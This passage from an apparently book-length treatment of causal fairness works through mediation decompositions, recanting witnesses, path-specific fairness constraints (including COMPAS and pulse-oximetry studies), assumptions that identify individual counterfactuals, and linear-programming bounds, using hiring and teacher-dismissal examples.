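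Suppose a company hires partly on the basis of relevant experience. A is 0 for women and 1 for men, M is 1 for applicants with experience, and Y is 1 for those the company hires. There is no hidden confounding, and the records contain these rates:

| | Share with experience | Hiring rate without experience | Hiring rate with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (A = 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Men (A = 1) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

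The mediation formula combines either group's experience with either group's treatment:

| Company treats applicants as | Applicants have the experience of | Calculation | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| women | women | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.36 |
| men | women | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.50 |
| women | men | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| men | men | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.65 |

The total effect of being a man instead of a woman is 0.65 − 0.36 = 0.29. The direct effect is 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14, and the indirect effect is 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.26, which is 0.03 less than the total effect.

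The missing 0.03 comes from an interaction between sex and experience. Experience raises the hiring rate by 0.4 for applicants whom the company treats as women and by 0.5 for those it treats as men. If women had men's careers, another 30 percent of them would have experience. If the company also treated these women as men, their experience would raise their hiring rate by 0.5 instead of 0.4, which would add 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the hiring rate for women overall. The direct effect leaves this out because it keeps experience at women's level, and the indirect effect leaves it out because the company still treats the applicants as women.

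For an exact decomposition, one of the two effects has to start from the other end. The reverse indirect effect begins with men and gives them women's experience, while the company still treats them as men. It is 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15, and

total effect = direct effect − reverse indirect effect = 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29

Shpitser, alone and with Nabi, defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. This would make the indirect effect 0.15 here, and the two effects always add up to the total. One could equally keep the indirect effect of 0.12 and measure the direct effect with men's experience, which gives 0.65 − 0.48 = 0.17. The direct share of the gap is therefore 48 percent if the direct effect is calculated first and 59 percent if the indirect effect is.

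A company defending itself would prefer the first figure, and a plaintiff would prefer the second. The plaintiff can argue that the extra 0.03 exists only because the company rewards men more for the same experience. The company can reply that the 0.03 would also disappear if men and women had equal experience.

This problem does not arise in a linear model without interactions, such as the one for the teachers' ratings. Psychologists have long relied on such models. Shpitser cites an estimate that about 60 percent of recent papers in leading social psychology journals contained a mediation test. The two standard methods used in these tests give the same result for continuous outcomes without interactions, but can give different results for yes-or-no outcomes such as hiring.

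### The recanting witness

With several mediators, the analyst may want the effect along one particular path, and this can fail even without hidden confounding. Suppose a company considers applicants' experience W and their last salary Z. Sex affects experience, and experience affects salary:

A → W → Z → Y and W → Y

A court might let the company reward experience but object to its rewarding past salary. The unfair effect then runs along A → W → Z → Y and excludes A → W → Y. To measure it for women, we keep their own experience for the direct arrow into the decision and give them the salary they would have had with a man's experience. After unnesting, the hiring rate is

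Σ_{w, w′, z} P(Y_{w, z} = 1) × P(Z_{w′} = z) × P(W_woman = w, W_man = w′)

Experiments can determine the first two factors. The third is the joint distribution of the same person's experience as a woman and as a man, which no experiment on experience can determine.

Avin and colleagues call a variable like W a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it has to behave as if the attribute had one value along one path and a different value along the other.

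The proof uses two models, which can be translated into hiring as follows. Applicants come in three equally common types. An applicant's last salary is high exactly when the applicant has experience. The company hires everybody who has experience or a high last salary, and half of the rest by lottery.

| Type | First model: experience as a woman | First model: experience as a man | Second model: experience as a woman | Second model: experience as a man |
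|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no |

In both models, one third of women and two thirds of men have experience, and the hiring rate is 2/3 for women and 5/6 for men. All experiments also give the same results in both models. If women kept their own experience but had the salaries they would have had as men, everyone in the first model would have either experience or a high salary, so the women's hiring rate would rise from 2/3 to 1. In the second model, type 3 applicants would have neither, so it would rise only to 5/6. The unfair effect is therefore 1/3 in the first model and 1/6 in the second, and which model is right cannot be determined from any data on these variables.

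A variable W is a recanting witness if the attribute affects W along a chosen path, and W affects the decision both along a chosen path and along one outside the chosen set. In a Markovian model, a path-specific effect is identifiable from experiments exactly when there is no recanting witness. Identifiable effects are therefore those in which the chosen and excluded paths can separate at the attribute, so that each later variable has to respond to only one attribute value.

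In the original example, AZT, an early AIDS drug, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Researchers might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had not received AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness and this effect cannot be identified. The corresponding effect for painkillers can be identified, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

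### The recanting district

Shpitser extended the rule to models with hidden confounding. To apply the extended rule, one removes the attribute from the graph and finds the c-components, also called districts, of the remaining variables that affect the decision. A district is a recanting district if the attribute has an arrow into it that starts a chosen path and an arrow into it that starts an excluded path. These may be the same arrow, and in that special case the variable it points to is a recanting witness.

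A path-specific effect is identifiable from experiments if and only if there is no recanting district. If there is none, the effect is identifiable from records alone if and only if the total effect is. To derive the formula, Shpitser starts with the formula for the total effect, which has one factor per component, and changes the attribute value in the factors for components that excluded arrows enter. In the hiring example, the formula for P(Y_a′ = y) is Σ_m P(y | a′, m) × P(m | a′). Changing a′ to a in the second factor gives the mediation formula.

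An example from Nabi and Shpitser illustrates how much depends on which paths count as unfair. A construction firm hires on the basis of a strength test W. Sex affects the number of children M, the test result and the decision. The number of children affects the other two as well, and it shares an unrecorded cause with the decision:

A → M, A → W, A → Y, M → W, M → Y, W → Y and M ↔ Y

They consider it acceptable for sex to affect hiring through strength, but not directly or through the number of children. Without A, the components are {M, Y} and {W}. Both unfair arrows lead into the first and the only fair arrow leads into the second, so there is no conflict. The hiring rate for women, with sex changed to male along the unfair paths only, is

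Σ_{m, w} P(Y = 1 | man, m, w) × P(w | woman, m) × P(m | man)

The unfair effect is this rate minus women's actual rate. (Nabi and Shpitser's printed formula subtracts the rate for the other sex, which measures the path through the strength test instead.)

If the court objected only to the direct path, the effect would no longer be identifiable, because the applicant's sex would have to be set to female for M and male for Y, and M and Y share a hidden cause.

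Zhang, Wu and Wu proposed in 2017 that when an effect is not identifiable, analysts should cut arrows out of the causal graph until it is. Nabi and Shpitser reject this as "redefining success", since a repair based on a graph the analyst believes to be false gives no assurance about real applicants. They suggest measuring the hidden cause, computing bounds, or constraining a larger effect that is identifiable. For the construction firm, the last option would mean removing the combined effect of the direct path and the path through children. This limits the smaller effect only if all the paths work in the same direction. If the firm favoured women directly but penalised them for having children, the two effects could cancel out to zero despite both forms of unfairness.

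### Training predictors with path-specific effects

Nabi and Shpitser used these formulas to train predictors as well as to measure discrimination. The analyst first decides which paths are unfair and how large an unfair effect to tolerate, then fits the model to the data as closely as possible while keeping the estimated unfair effect within that limit. Nabi and Shpitser describe the result as a distribution for a hypothetical "fair world" that is as close as possible to the actual distribution.

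They tested this on records of more than 11,000 people in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, had scored in 2013 and 2014. The task was to predict reoffending within two years for Black and white defendants. They assumed for illustration that using prior convictions was fair even if race had influenced them, so only the direct effect of race was unfair. In an ordinary model, a change from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. They then required this ratio to lie between 0.95 and 1.05:

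| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 67.8% |
| Direct effect of race constrained | 66.4% |
| Race left out | 64.0% |

The constraint reduced accuracy less than leaving race out did. As in the example of the insurer and the red cars, a model can use the attribute to correct for its influence.

Nabi and Shpitser also estimated the direct effect of race on the COMPAS score and found an odds ratio of 2.1. They concluded that the tool was severely discriminatory, although race was not an input. Their graph contained only race, prior convictions, age, gender and the outcome. The direct effect therefore includes every influence of race that does not pass through prior convictions, including influences through family history and social status, which COMPAS also considers. Some of these influences may be as objectionable as using race itself, but the odds ratio does not separate them.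 The estimate also depends on the assumption that no unrecorded factor affects both prior convictions and the score.

The trained model is difficult to apply to a new person because their record comes from the actual world rather than the fair one. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore the parts of the record whose distribution the training has changed, and average over the values those parts could have had in the fair world. In some versions, the prediction would ignore even an applicant's own experience. Nabi and Shpitser regard some loss of information as unavoidable, but it can hurt people whose records are unusually good.

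Chiappa's 2019 method tries to keep this information by correcting the parts of a person's record that the attribute has affected along unfair paths and basing the decision on the corrected record. In the linear ratings example, suppose the district considers it unfair to hold the effect of class level on test scores against a teacher. The method would then replace the class average of 62 with the earlier counterfactual of 72. A colleague whose low-level class averaged 50 would have a corrected average of 60. The method thus preserves the difference between the two teachers, which averaging over possible test scores would erase. However, it requires abduction for each individual, so the corrections depend on the assumed equations. It approximates this abduction with neural networks.

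Later work still constrains effects by path. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measures how much accuracy a predictor loses when the effect along each path is removed. In its analysis of a credit dataset, the direct and spurious effects of the protected attribute on predicted default were already close to zero, so removing them changed the predictor very little. Only removing the indirect effect seemed to reduce the disparity, and a lender is most likely to defend indirect paths as legitimate.

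### Pulse oximeters in intensive care

A medical study shows what identifying a path-specific effect involves in practice. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and they tend to overestimate it for people with dark skin, whose oxygen may be dangerously low despite a reassuring reading. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether these errors affect how often and for how long doctors put Black patients on a ventilator, compared with white patients.

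Their graph has five groups of variables:

- A is race;
- C is age, gender and illness before admission;
- W is laboratory results and vital signs after admission;
- V is the oximeter reading, the more accurate blood test for oxygen, and the difference between the two;
- Y is ventilation, either whether it happened or how long it lasted.

Race can affect ventilation directly, through W, through V, and through W and then V. Zhang and colleagues wanted the effect along A → V → Y alone. They compare the outcome for Black patients with the outcome if the oxygen measurements had been those of white patients with the same laboratory results and vital signs:

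E[Y_Black] − E[Y_{Black, V_{White, W_Black}}]

E stands for the average. The second term contains one counterfactual inside another, so it takes two rounds of unnesting. Without hidden confounding of the mediators or the outcome, it becomes

Σ_{c, w, v} E[Y | Black, w, v, c] × P(v | White, w, c) × P(w | Black, c) × P(c)

Identification depends on the choice of paths. If the target had been the effect along every path through the oxygen measurements, including A → W → V → Y, W would have been a recanting witness, because it also affects ventilation along a path that avoids V.

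Zhang and colleagues prove that their effect is unidentifiable if W and V share an unobserved cause. W and V then belong to the same c-component, but the effect requires W to respond as if the patient were Black and V as if the patient were white. Unrecorded lung damage could easily be such a cause, since it would affect both breathing rate and oxygen levels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates would be wrong in that case. The combined indirect effect through W and V would still be identifiable, because both would respond to the same race.

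The data came from eICU, which covers hospitals across the United States, and MIMIC-IV, from one hospital in Boston. The estimation method combines models of the outcome with weights based on how likely patients of each race are to have given measurements, so that errors in one part matter less if the other is accurate. The estimated effects of the oxygen path for Black patients were:

| Dataset | Admissions | Ventilation rate | Length of ventilation |
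|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 37,222 | −0.21 percentage points | +2.3 hours |
| MIMIC-IV | 4,897 | −0.46 percentage points | +7.4 hours |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in oxygen measurements have little effect on whether doctors ventilate a patient and a larger effect on how long they do. They also repeated the analysis without W, which an earlier study of oxygen treatment had left out. Omitting W could exaggerate the disparity or even reverse it.

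The reported 95 percent intervals are very narrow. For MIMIC-IV, the interval for the length of ventilation is 6.9 to 7.9 hours, although the dataset has only about 400 Black patients. The intervals may describe the precision of the average over 500 resampled datasets instead of the uncertainty of the effect. If so, the correct intervals would be more than 20 times wider, and all four would include zero.

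Even a precise estimate would not isolate the fault in the device. V includes the blood test, so the path also carries any real difference in oxygen levels between Black and white patients with similar laboratory results. The analysis also includes only patients who had a blood test close to an oximeter reading. Doctors have less reason to order a blood test when the reading looks normal, so the analysis may exclude the patients most harmed by falsely reassuring readings.

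## Assumptions about mechanisms that make individual counterfactuals identifiable

A recanting witness prevents identification because the graph does not specify how a person's experience as a woman relates to the same person's experience as a man. The question about the teacher who kept her job cannot be answered for a similar reason, since models that link her two possible outcomes in different ways fit all the data. An analyst can supply the missing link by restricting the form of the equations. If an equation is simple enough, a person's record determines the exact value of its background variable, which papers on this subject call noise. Abduction then has one solution, and the remaining two steps give one answer.

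### Linear equations and additive noise

Linearity is the strongest of these assumptions. In the ratings example, a class's average test score was X = 60 + 10A + U_X, so teaching a high-level class would raise the average by exactly 10 points for every teacher. Without hidden confounding, a regression recovers the coefficient of 10. A teacher's counterfactual score is then her actual score plus 10 if she taught a low-level class, or minus 10 if she taught a high-level one.

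An additive-noise model allows any function in place of the straight line. The equation is Y = f(A, Z) + U, where Z stands for the other direct causes, such as the area. The gain from a high-level class can differ between areas, but two teachers in the same area still gain the same amount. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *CAFE* that if every equation has this form and the noise variables are independent, the data and the causal graph determine each individual's counterfactual outcome.

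Data can contradict this assumption. The noise has the same distribution whatever the attribute, so outcomes must be equally spread out in both groups. Suppose the scores of low-level classes had a standard deviation of 10 points and those of high-level classes only 5. No additive-noise equation would fit, but one that also rescales the noise would. One teacher's low-level class averaged 62, a fifth of a standard deviation above the mean of 60. The same relative position among high-level classes, whose mean is 70, would give her an average of 71 instead of the earlier 72. Her colleague whose class averaged 50 would get 65 instead of 60.

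Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, classify such equations as bijective mechanisms. A mechanism is bijective if, once the direct causes are fixed, each possible outcome comes from exactly one value of the noise.

| Form | Equation | What abduction recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Y = α + βA + γZ + U | u = y − α − βa − γz |
| Additive noise | Y = f(A, Z) + U | u = y − f(a, z) |
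| Location-scale | Y = f(A, Z) + s(A, Z) × U, with s positive | u = (y − f(a, z)) / s(a, z) |
| Post-nonlinear | Y = h(f(A, Z) + U), with h invertible | u = h⁻¹(y) − f(a, z) |
| Strictly monotone | Y = g(A, Z, U), always rising with U | the rank of u |

### Keeping a person's rank

Strict monotonicity requires only that the outcome always rise with a single noise variable, by any amounts and along any curve. To see why this is enough, consider people with the same Z. Without hidden confounding, U has the same distribution among those with attribute a and those with a′. Since Y rises with U, ranking people by their outcomes also ranks them by U. Someone whose outcome is at the 58th percentile with attribute a therefore has a U at the 58th percentile, and would have an outcome at the 58th percentile with a′:

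y_a′ = F_a′⁻¹(F_a(y | z) | z)

Here F_a(y | z) is the share of people with attribute a and characteristics z whose outcome is at most y, and F_a′⁻¹ converts a share back into an outcome for people with a′. Both come from the records. If the scores in the example are normally distributed, about 58 percent of low-level classes average 62 or less, and the 58th percentile for high-level classes is 71, as before.

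Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues extend the result to some cases with hidden confounding. Their extension requires an instrument, a variable that influences the attribute, is independent of the noise, and affects the outcome only through the attribute. For example, a lottery that partly decided which teachers got which classes could serve as an instrument.

In *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) assume directly that people keep their ranks. This assumption is slightly weaker because it allows a person's noise to differ between the two worlds, as long as the order of people stays the same. Their method estimates the counterfactual outcome without fitting the equations or recovering the noise.

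In the district, rank preservation means that the teacher with the best results among weak classes would also have the best results among strong ones. This is false if some teachers are better at keeping up the pace and others at being patient. With a continuous outcome and no hidden confounding, data cannot disprove rank preservation, because an analyst can always match the ranks of two groups and obtain a monotone equation that fits. An analyst who replaces additive noise with this weaker assumption therefore can no longer test the assumption being made.

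*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) shows how much individual counterfactuals can depend on the assumed mechanism. In an imaginary randomised trial, average health at dose t is m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14), and individual outcomes are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. Alice took a dose of 4 and had an outcome of 5, far below the average of 7.8. If Y = m(t) + U, where U is fixed for each person, her outcome with a dose of 6 would have been 6.9. A second model uses the same equation for doses below 5 but Y = m(t) − U for higher doses. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, this model fits the trial equally well, but it gives Alice an outcome of 12.6 at a dose of 6, far above the average of 9.7.

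De Lara concludes that rank preservation is an assumption analysts choose rather than something they learn from data. He proposes models that separate this assumption from the testable part, so an analyst can change one without changing the other. An auditor could then report how a verdict on individual fairness changes with the assumption.

### Monotonicity for yes-or-no decisions

Ranks are no help with dismissals, since all teachers who keep their jobs have the same outcome. (Wu and colleagues give a version of their assumption that allows ties, but a yes-or-no outcome satisfies it only if the attribute changes nobody's outcome.)

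The usual assumption for yes-or-no decisions, also called monotonicity, is that the attribute can affect the decision in only one direction. In the teachers' case, anyone who would lose her job with a high-level class would also lose it with a low-level one.

Monotonicity rules out one of the four types of teacher, those who lose their jobs only with high-level classes. The shares of the other three types add up to 1, so the two firing rates determine them. In high-income areas these shares are the same as in the original model, so the answer for the teacher who kept her job is again 0.196. This answer now requires only the firing rates and monotonicity instead of a full set of equations. The 0.75 rule, which gave 0.268, violates monotonicity because it makes some teachers lose their jobs only with high-level classes.

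Data can refute monotonicity, which here means that no teacher would be fired with a high-level class but keep their job with a low-level one. Under the assumed graph, monotonicity implies that the firing rate in every area is at least as high for low-level classes as for high-level ones. This holds in high-income areas, where the rate is 0.25 for low-level classes and 0.0675 for high-level ones. It doesn't hold in low-income areas, where the rates are 0.01 and 0.02. Monotonicity is therefore false if the graph is correct, and at least 1 percent of teachers in low-income areas would keep their jobs only with a low-level class.

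An analyst who saw only the district-wide rates under intervention that Makhlouf and colleagues report, 0.13 and 0.044, would miss the violation of monotonicity, and the resulting error can be large. Of the 500 teachers with low-level classes, 29 lost their jobs. If all 500 had taught high-level classes, about 15 would have lost their jobs. Under monotonicity, those 15 must be among the 29, so the other 14, or 49 percent, would have kept their jobs. But 25 of the 29 worked in high-income areas, where 100 teachers had low-level classes and only about 7 of them would have lost their jobs with high-level ones. At least 18 of the 29, or 63 percent, would therefore have kept their jobs, so the 49 percent figure is impossible.

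The analyst could instead assume monotonicity separately in each area, in opposite directions. This fits the data and gives the original model's answer of 63 percent. But if the analyst picks each direction by looking at the firing rates, no data can contradict the assumption. The assumption would then need other support, such as evidence that schools in low-income areas are more lenient towards teachers of weak classes. Passing the test doesn't provide that support, because the 0.75 rule also passes it in high-income areas.

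Refuting monotonicity with real data would also require a sample of more than 1,000 teachers. The reversal in low-income areas rests on 2 dismissals among 100 teachers compared with 4 among 400, and one fewer dismissal in the smaller group would make the rates equal.

Monotonicity excludes in advance the pattern that Kusner and colleagues warned about, in which a system favours some members of a group and penalises others. The assumption is still tempting in discrimination cases, since it seems safe to suppose that an employer biased against women never hired a woman because she was a woman.

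### The law-school experiment

In 2017, Kusner and colleagues made an early attempt to build such assumptions into fair predictors, using a survey of 163 American law schools to predict students' first-year grades. Their two predictors rest on different models of how race and sex affect grades and entrance exam scores.

The latent-knowledge model assumes a hidden quantity K, the student's knowledge, which is normally distributed and independent of race and sex. Earlier and first-year grades vary randomly around linear functions of K, race and sex. The exam score follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, and the logarithm of its mean is also a linear function of K, race and sex. Statistical software then infers the probable values of K from each student's record.

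In the additive-noise model, which has no K, each score is a linear function of race and sex plus an error term. The predictor takes the error terms for the exam and the earlier grades as its inputs.

Kusner and colleagues fitted four predictors to 80 percent of the students and tested them on the rest:

| Predictor | Inputs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | exam score, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
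| Unaware | exam score, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair K | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | error terms for exam score and earlier grades | 0.918 |

These errors measure how well each predictor matched actual grades, so they provide no evidence about the unobserved counterfactuals. To check the first two predictors for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the latent-knowledge model was true, used it to simulate students with a different race or sex, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. Changing race shifted the Full model's predictions, but changing sex made little difference because sex had almost no effect on the scores in the fitted model.

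Matching distributions would not have proved counterfactual fairness, since gains for some students and losses for others can cancel out.

The individual counterfactuals also depend on the model one adopts. A change of race multiplies a student's expected exam score by a fixed factor in the latent-knowledge model, but adds a fixed number of points in the additive model. With a factor of 1.1, a student with an expected score of 20 would gain 2 points and one with 40 would gain 4, while the additive model might give both 3. Even if one model fits the observed scores better, that does not confirm the counterfactual scores it gives for any particular student.

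Both models also assume that the student's hidden strengths are independent of race. Under this assumption, the entire average gap in scores between racial groups is due to effects of race, and none of it to a shared cause. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that even experiments on every variable generally could not falsify structural equations, and wrote that analysts should treat the untestable parts of a model as provisional conjectures.

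### Neural networks that learn the mechanism

Later researchers replaced hand-picked equations with neural networks. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) describe these deep structural causal models in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*. For each variable, the analyst trains a network that takes random noise and the variable's direct causes as inputs, until its outputs have the same distribution as the data. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst runs the network backward to find the noise behind a person's record, changes the attribute and runs the network forward again. Normalizing flows can be inverted exactly, but other networks need a second network to approximate the inverse.

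Training aims only at matching the observed distribution, and two models can match it perfectly yet disagree about every individual. In an example from Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, an attribute A is 0 or 1 with equal probability and U is uniform between 0 and 1. In both of the following models, Y = U when A = 1. When A = 0, the equations differ:

- Rising model: Y = U − 1
- Falling model: Y = −U

In both models, people with A = 0 have outcomes spread evenly between −1 and 0. For a person with A = 0 and Y = −0.2, the outcome had A been 1 would have been 0.8 under the rising model and 0.2 under the falling one. Both models have exact inverses, so abduction gives a single answer within each. But the data identify the counterfactual only if every model that fits them gives the same answer, which here requires the analyst to assume that Y rises with U for both values of A.

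Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman suggest a stress test in which the analyst trains one network, then trains a second to fit the data equally well while producing counterfactuals as different as possible from the first's. In a case that satisfied monotonicity, any difference in the counterfactuals immediately worsened the fit. In a case with two-dimensional noise, the fit did not worsen until the counterfactuals differed by about as much as the intervention typically changed the outcome.

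A large disagreement shows that the counterfactuals are unreliable, but a small one is harder to interpret. The second network may have failed to find a rival model that exists, or its design may exclude such models. In the monotone case, the analysts had built the correct form of the equation into both networks.

### Noise of several dimensions

Ranks are well defined for a single score, but a record often contains several results that depend on the same hidden traits. Suppose it lists a class's average scores in reading and mathematics, and both depend on two noise variables. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that fitting the data is not enough in general to identify counterfactuals, even if the mechanism is bijective. Two independent, normally distributed noise variables form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. A model could rotate the cloud for low-level classes but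 not for high-level ones. The distribution of scores would not change, but each teacher would get different counterfactual scores.

Chen and Du (2025) prove in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* that exogenously isomorphic models agree on every counterfactual. Two models are exogenously isomorphic if a one-to-one relabelling of each noise variable's values turns one into the other, and the relabelling does not depend on the variable's direct causes. Measuring a teacher's skill as a percentile instead of in points is such a relabelling, but rotating the noise only for low-level classes is not.

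They also show that all models that fit the data are isomorphic if the analyst knows the causal order of the variables, there is no hidden confounding, and the mechanisms are "triangular monotone". In the example, the last condition means that the reading score depends on one noise variable, the mathematics score depends on that variable and a second one, and each score always rises, or always falls, as its own noise variable increases.

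These conditions identify every counterfactual in the model, including nested ones. A recanting witness therefore no longer prevents identification, provided the variables are continuous. However, the analyst has to decide which score comes first. If reading comes first, a teacher keeps her rank in reading, and then her rank in mathematics among classes with the same reading score. Starting with mathematics can give different answers.

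*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) avoids choosing an order by assuming that the mechanism is an optimal-transport map. Such a map turns the noise distribution into the outcome distribution while minimizing the average squared distance that points move. For smooth distributions, exactly one map does this, so the data determine each person's counterfactual if there is no hidden confounding and the analyst fixes the noise distribution. The paper also proves results for some graphs with hidden confounding, including the front-door graph.

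De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also claim that the step from actual to counterfactual outcomes preserves a multidimensional form of rank. This can fail, because the step inverts one transport map and then applies another. Each map preserves order in their sense, but in two or more dimensions their composition may not. For example, stretching along one axis and then along a diagonal can rotate the vector between two people's outcomes by more than 90 degrees.

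In a simulation with known answers, an earlier neural method reconstructed a whole ellipse from a single point and its angle with an average error of 607 percent, while the optimal-transport method came within 1 percent. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also generated chest X-rays with the patient's race or sex changed, which an auditor could use to test a diagnostic system. They caution that scoring well on the usual image measures does not show that such images are causally valid.

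### Mechanisms that change direction

In some systems, the same noise has opposite effects in different circumstances. The 0.75 rule is an example, because a high U_Y protects teachers with high-level classes and endangers those with low-level ones. *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) studies similar reversals in robotics, where a small push can move an object in either direction depending on the point of contact.

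Two conditions can replace monotonicity. Each mechanism must be an invertible function of its noise when its direct causes are fixed, and the relabelling of noise that connects it to the corresponding mechanism in any other model with the same data must not depend on those causes. Under these conditions, models with the same causal order and data imply the same counterfactuals.

Invertibility alone does not make individual counterfactuals identifiable, even if Y is an invertible function of the noise U at every value of X. For example, one model could set Y = U, while another sets Y = U when X is positive and Y = −U when X is negative. If U is independent of X and normally distributed with mean zero, both models fit the same data equally well. But for a person with X = 1 and Y = 2, setting X to −1 leaves Y at 2 in the first model and changes it to −2 in the second.

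Identifiability depends mainly on the condition on relabelling, which comes close to assuming the conclusion because it directly rules out the differences between models that would imply different counterfactuals. The condition cannot be tested with data, because the models it compares fit the data equally well.

Tan and colleagues designed a network around these conditions. In simulations with abrupt reversals, its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a monotone model. It also predicted well whether a simulated robot would have opened a door under a different action. On a pushing task with few reversals, simpler predictors did as well or better. So allowing reversals helps when they occur, but an auditor with only personnel files would have no simulator for checking the network's answers.

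### Methods that avoid inversion

Some methods do not recover a person's noise, including the rank formula for a single outcome. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes another, conformal inference, which constructs an interval for a person's counterfactual outcome instead of a single value.

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage method for images. In its brain scan example, the first stage uses a causal model to calculate how changing one attribute, such as age, would affect others, such as brain volume. This stage uses abduction on single numbers and still relies on monotonicity, a known graph and no hidden confounding.

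The second stage edits the scan to match the new attributes. The usual approach runs an image generator backward to recover the noise behind the scan, then forward with the new attributes. Vishnubhatla and colleagues instead compare the directions in which the generator would move the scan under the old and new attributes, add up the differences, and shift the scan by the total. If the attributes stay the same, the total is zero and the method returns the scan's internal representation unchanged, as any counterfactual method should.

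The assumptions of the first stage identify the counterfactual attributes, but nothing identifies the rest of the image, such as the exact pattern of folds in the brain. Running an ordinary pretrained generator backward does not identify it either. Vishnubhatla and colleagues distinguish this numerical inversion from abduction, which is defined relative to a stated causal model and has whatever guarantees that model provides. They also prove that any two editing methods that fully produce the requested attributes score the same on every measure based on those attributes. Such measures therefore cannot show whether the edited scan still depicts the same patient.

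## Bounding fairness measures that cannot be identified

An auditor who cannot defend an assumption such as monotonicity can still report a range for a fairness measure. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) defines the best bounds on a counterfactual probability as its smallest and largest values over all structural causal models that reproduce the observed data. If the auditor also trusts a causal graph or has experimental results, the models must fit those too. If the quantity is identifiable, the two values are equal.

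There are infinitely many such models, since background variables can have any number of values and equations can take any form. In 1994, Balke and Pearl made the search finite by using response types, such as the four types of teacher described earlier. Every model implies a share for each type, so a search over the shares covers every model.

### The range for the teachers who kept their jobs

The graph and data do not determine how many of the teachers who had high-level classes and kept their jobs would have lost them with low-level classes. To find the range, let t be the share of teachers in high-income areas who would lose their jobs with either class, and s the same share in low-income areas. The firing rates that Makhlouf and colleagues give then fix all the other shares:

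| Type of teacher | Share in high-income areas | Share in low-income areas |
|---|---|---|
| Loses her job with either class | t | s |
| Loses it only with a low-level class | 0.25 − t | 0.01 − s |
| Loses it only with a high-level class | 0.0675 − t | 0.02 − s |
| Keeps it with either class | 0.6825 + t | 0.97 + s |

No share can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.0675 and s between 0 and 0.01. The share who would lose their jobs only with a low-level class is therefore between 0.1825 and 0.25 in high-income areas, and between 0 and 0.01 in low-income areas. Of the teachers with high-level classes, 80 percent work in high-income areas and 94.2 percent kept their jobs, which gives

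lowest value: (0.8 × 0.1825 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.942 = 0.155

highest value: (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.01) / 0.942 = 0.214

Between 73 and 101 of these 471 teachers would have lost their jobs with low-level classes.

This calculation is a small linear programme, a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to equations and inequalities that also involve only weighted sums of those unknowns. Here the unknowns are the shares of the types, which cannot be negative, must add up to 1, and must reproduce the firing rates. The teacher example leaves only one free number per area, so it can be solved by hand, but standard software can solve linear programmes with many thousands of unknowns.

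The interval cannot be narrowed at either end without a further assumption, because two systems with the same graph, the same records and the same results in every experiment give its lowest and highest values. The original firing system (t = 0.0675, s = 0.01) gives the lowest, and a system in which no teacher would lose her job with both kinds of class (t = s = 0) gives the highest. The 0.75 rule gave 100 teachers, one short of the maximum, because it leaves the low-income areas as they were.

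Recording more about the teachers can sometimes narrow the range. Suppose the district had randomised classes but never recorded the area. The auditor would know that 101 of the 500 teachers with high-level classes would lose their jobs with low-level ones, and that 29 of the 500 did lose their jobs. Even if all 29 were among the 101, at least 72 teachers kept their jobs but would have lost them with low-level classes. With the area recorded, the minimum is 73. This small gain arises only because the effect of class level is reversed in low-income areas.

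We can also use the same shares to assess the complaint of a teacher who had a low-level class and lost her job. Of the 29 such teachers, between 63 and 100 percent would have kept their jobs with high-level classes. The exact figure cannot be identified, but the class level probably made the difference for a teacher picked at random from the 29.

### A harmful product that helps most people

Balke and Pearl illustrated the use of bounds with an invented lawsuit. The maker of an antacid called PeptAid sends free samples to a random 10 percent of households in a city. Researchers record who received a sample, who took the product and who developed an ulcer in the following month. People with stomach pain may be more likely both to take an antacid and to develop an ulcer. Because of this hidden confounding, the effect of PeptAid is not identifiable.

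The random mailing still limits the possible answers, provided that a sample can affect ulcers only by changing whether people take PeptAid. People fall into four response types according to whether they would take PeptAid with and without a sample, and four according to whether they would develop an ulcer with and without PeptAid. The linear programme therefore has 16 unknowns, which are the shares of people with each combination of types. Solving it shows that PeptAid reduces the risk of an ulcer by between 15 and 23 percentage points on average.

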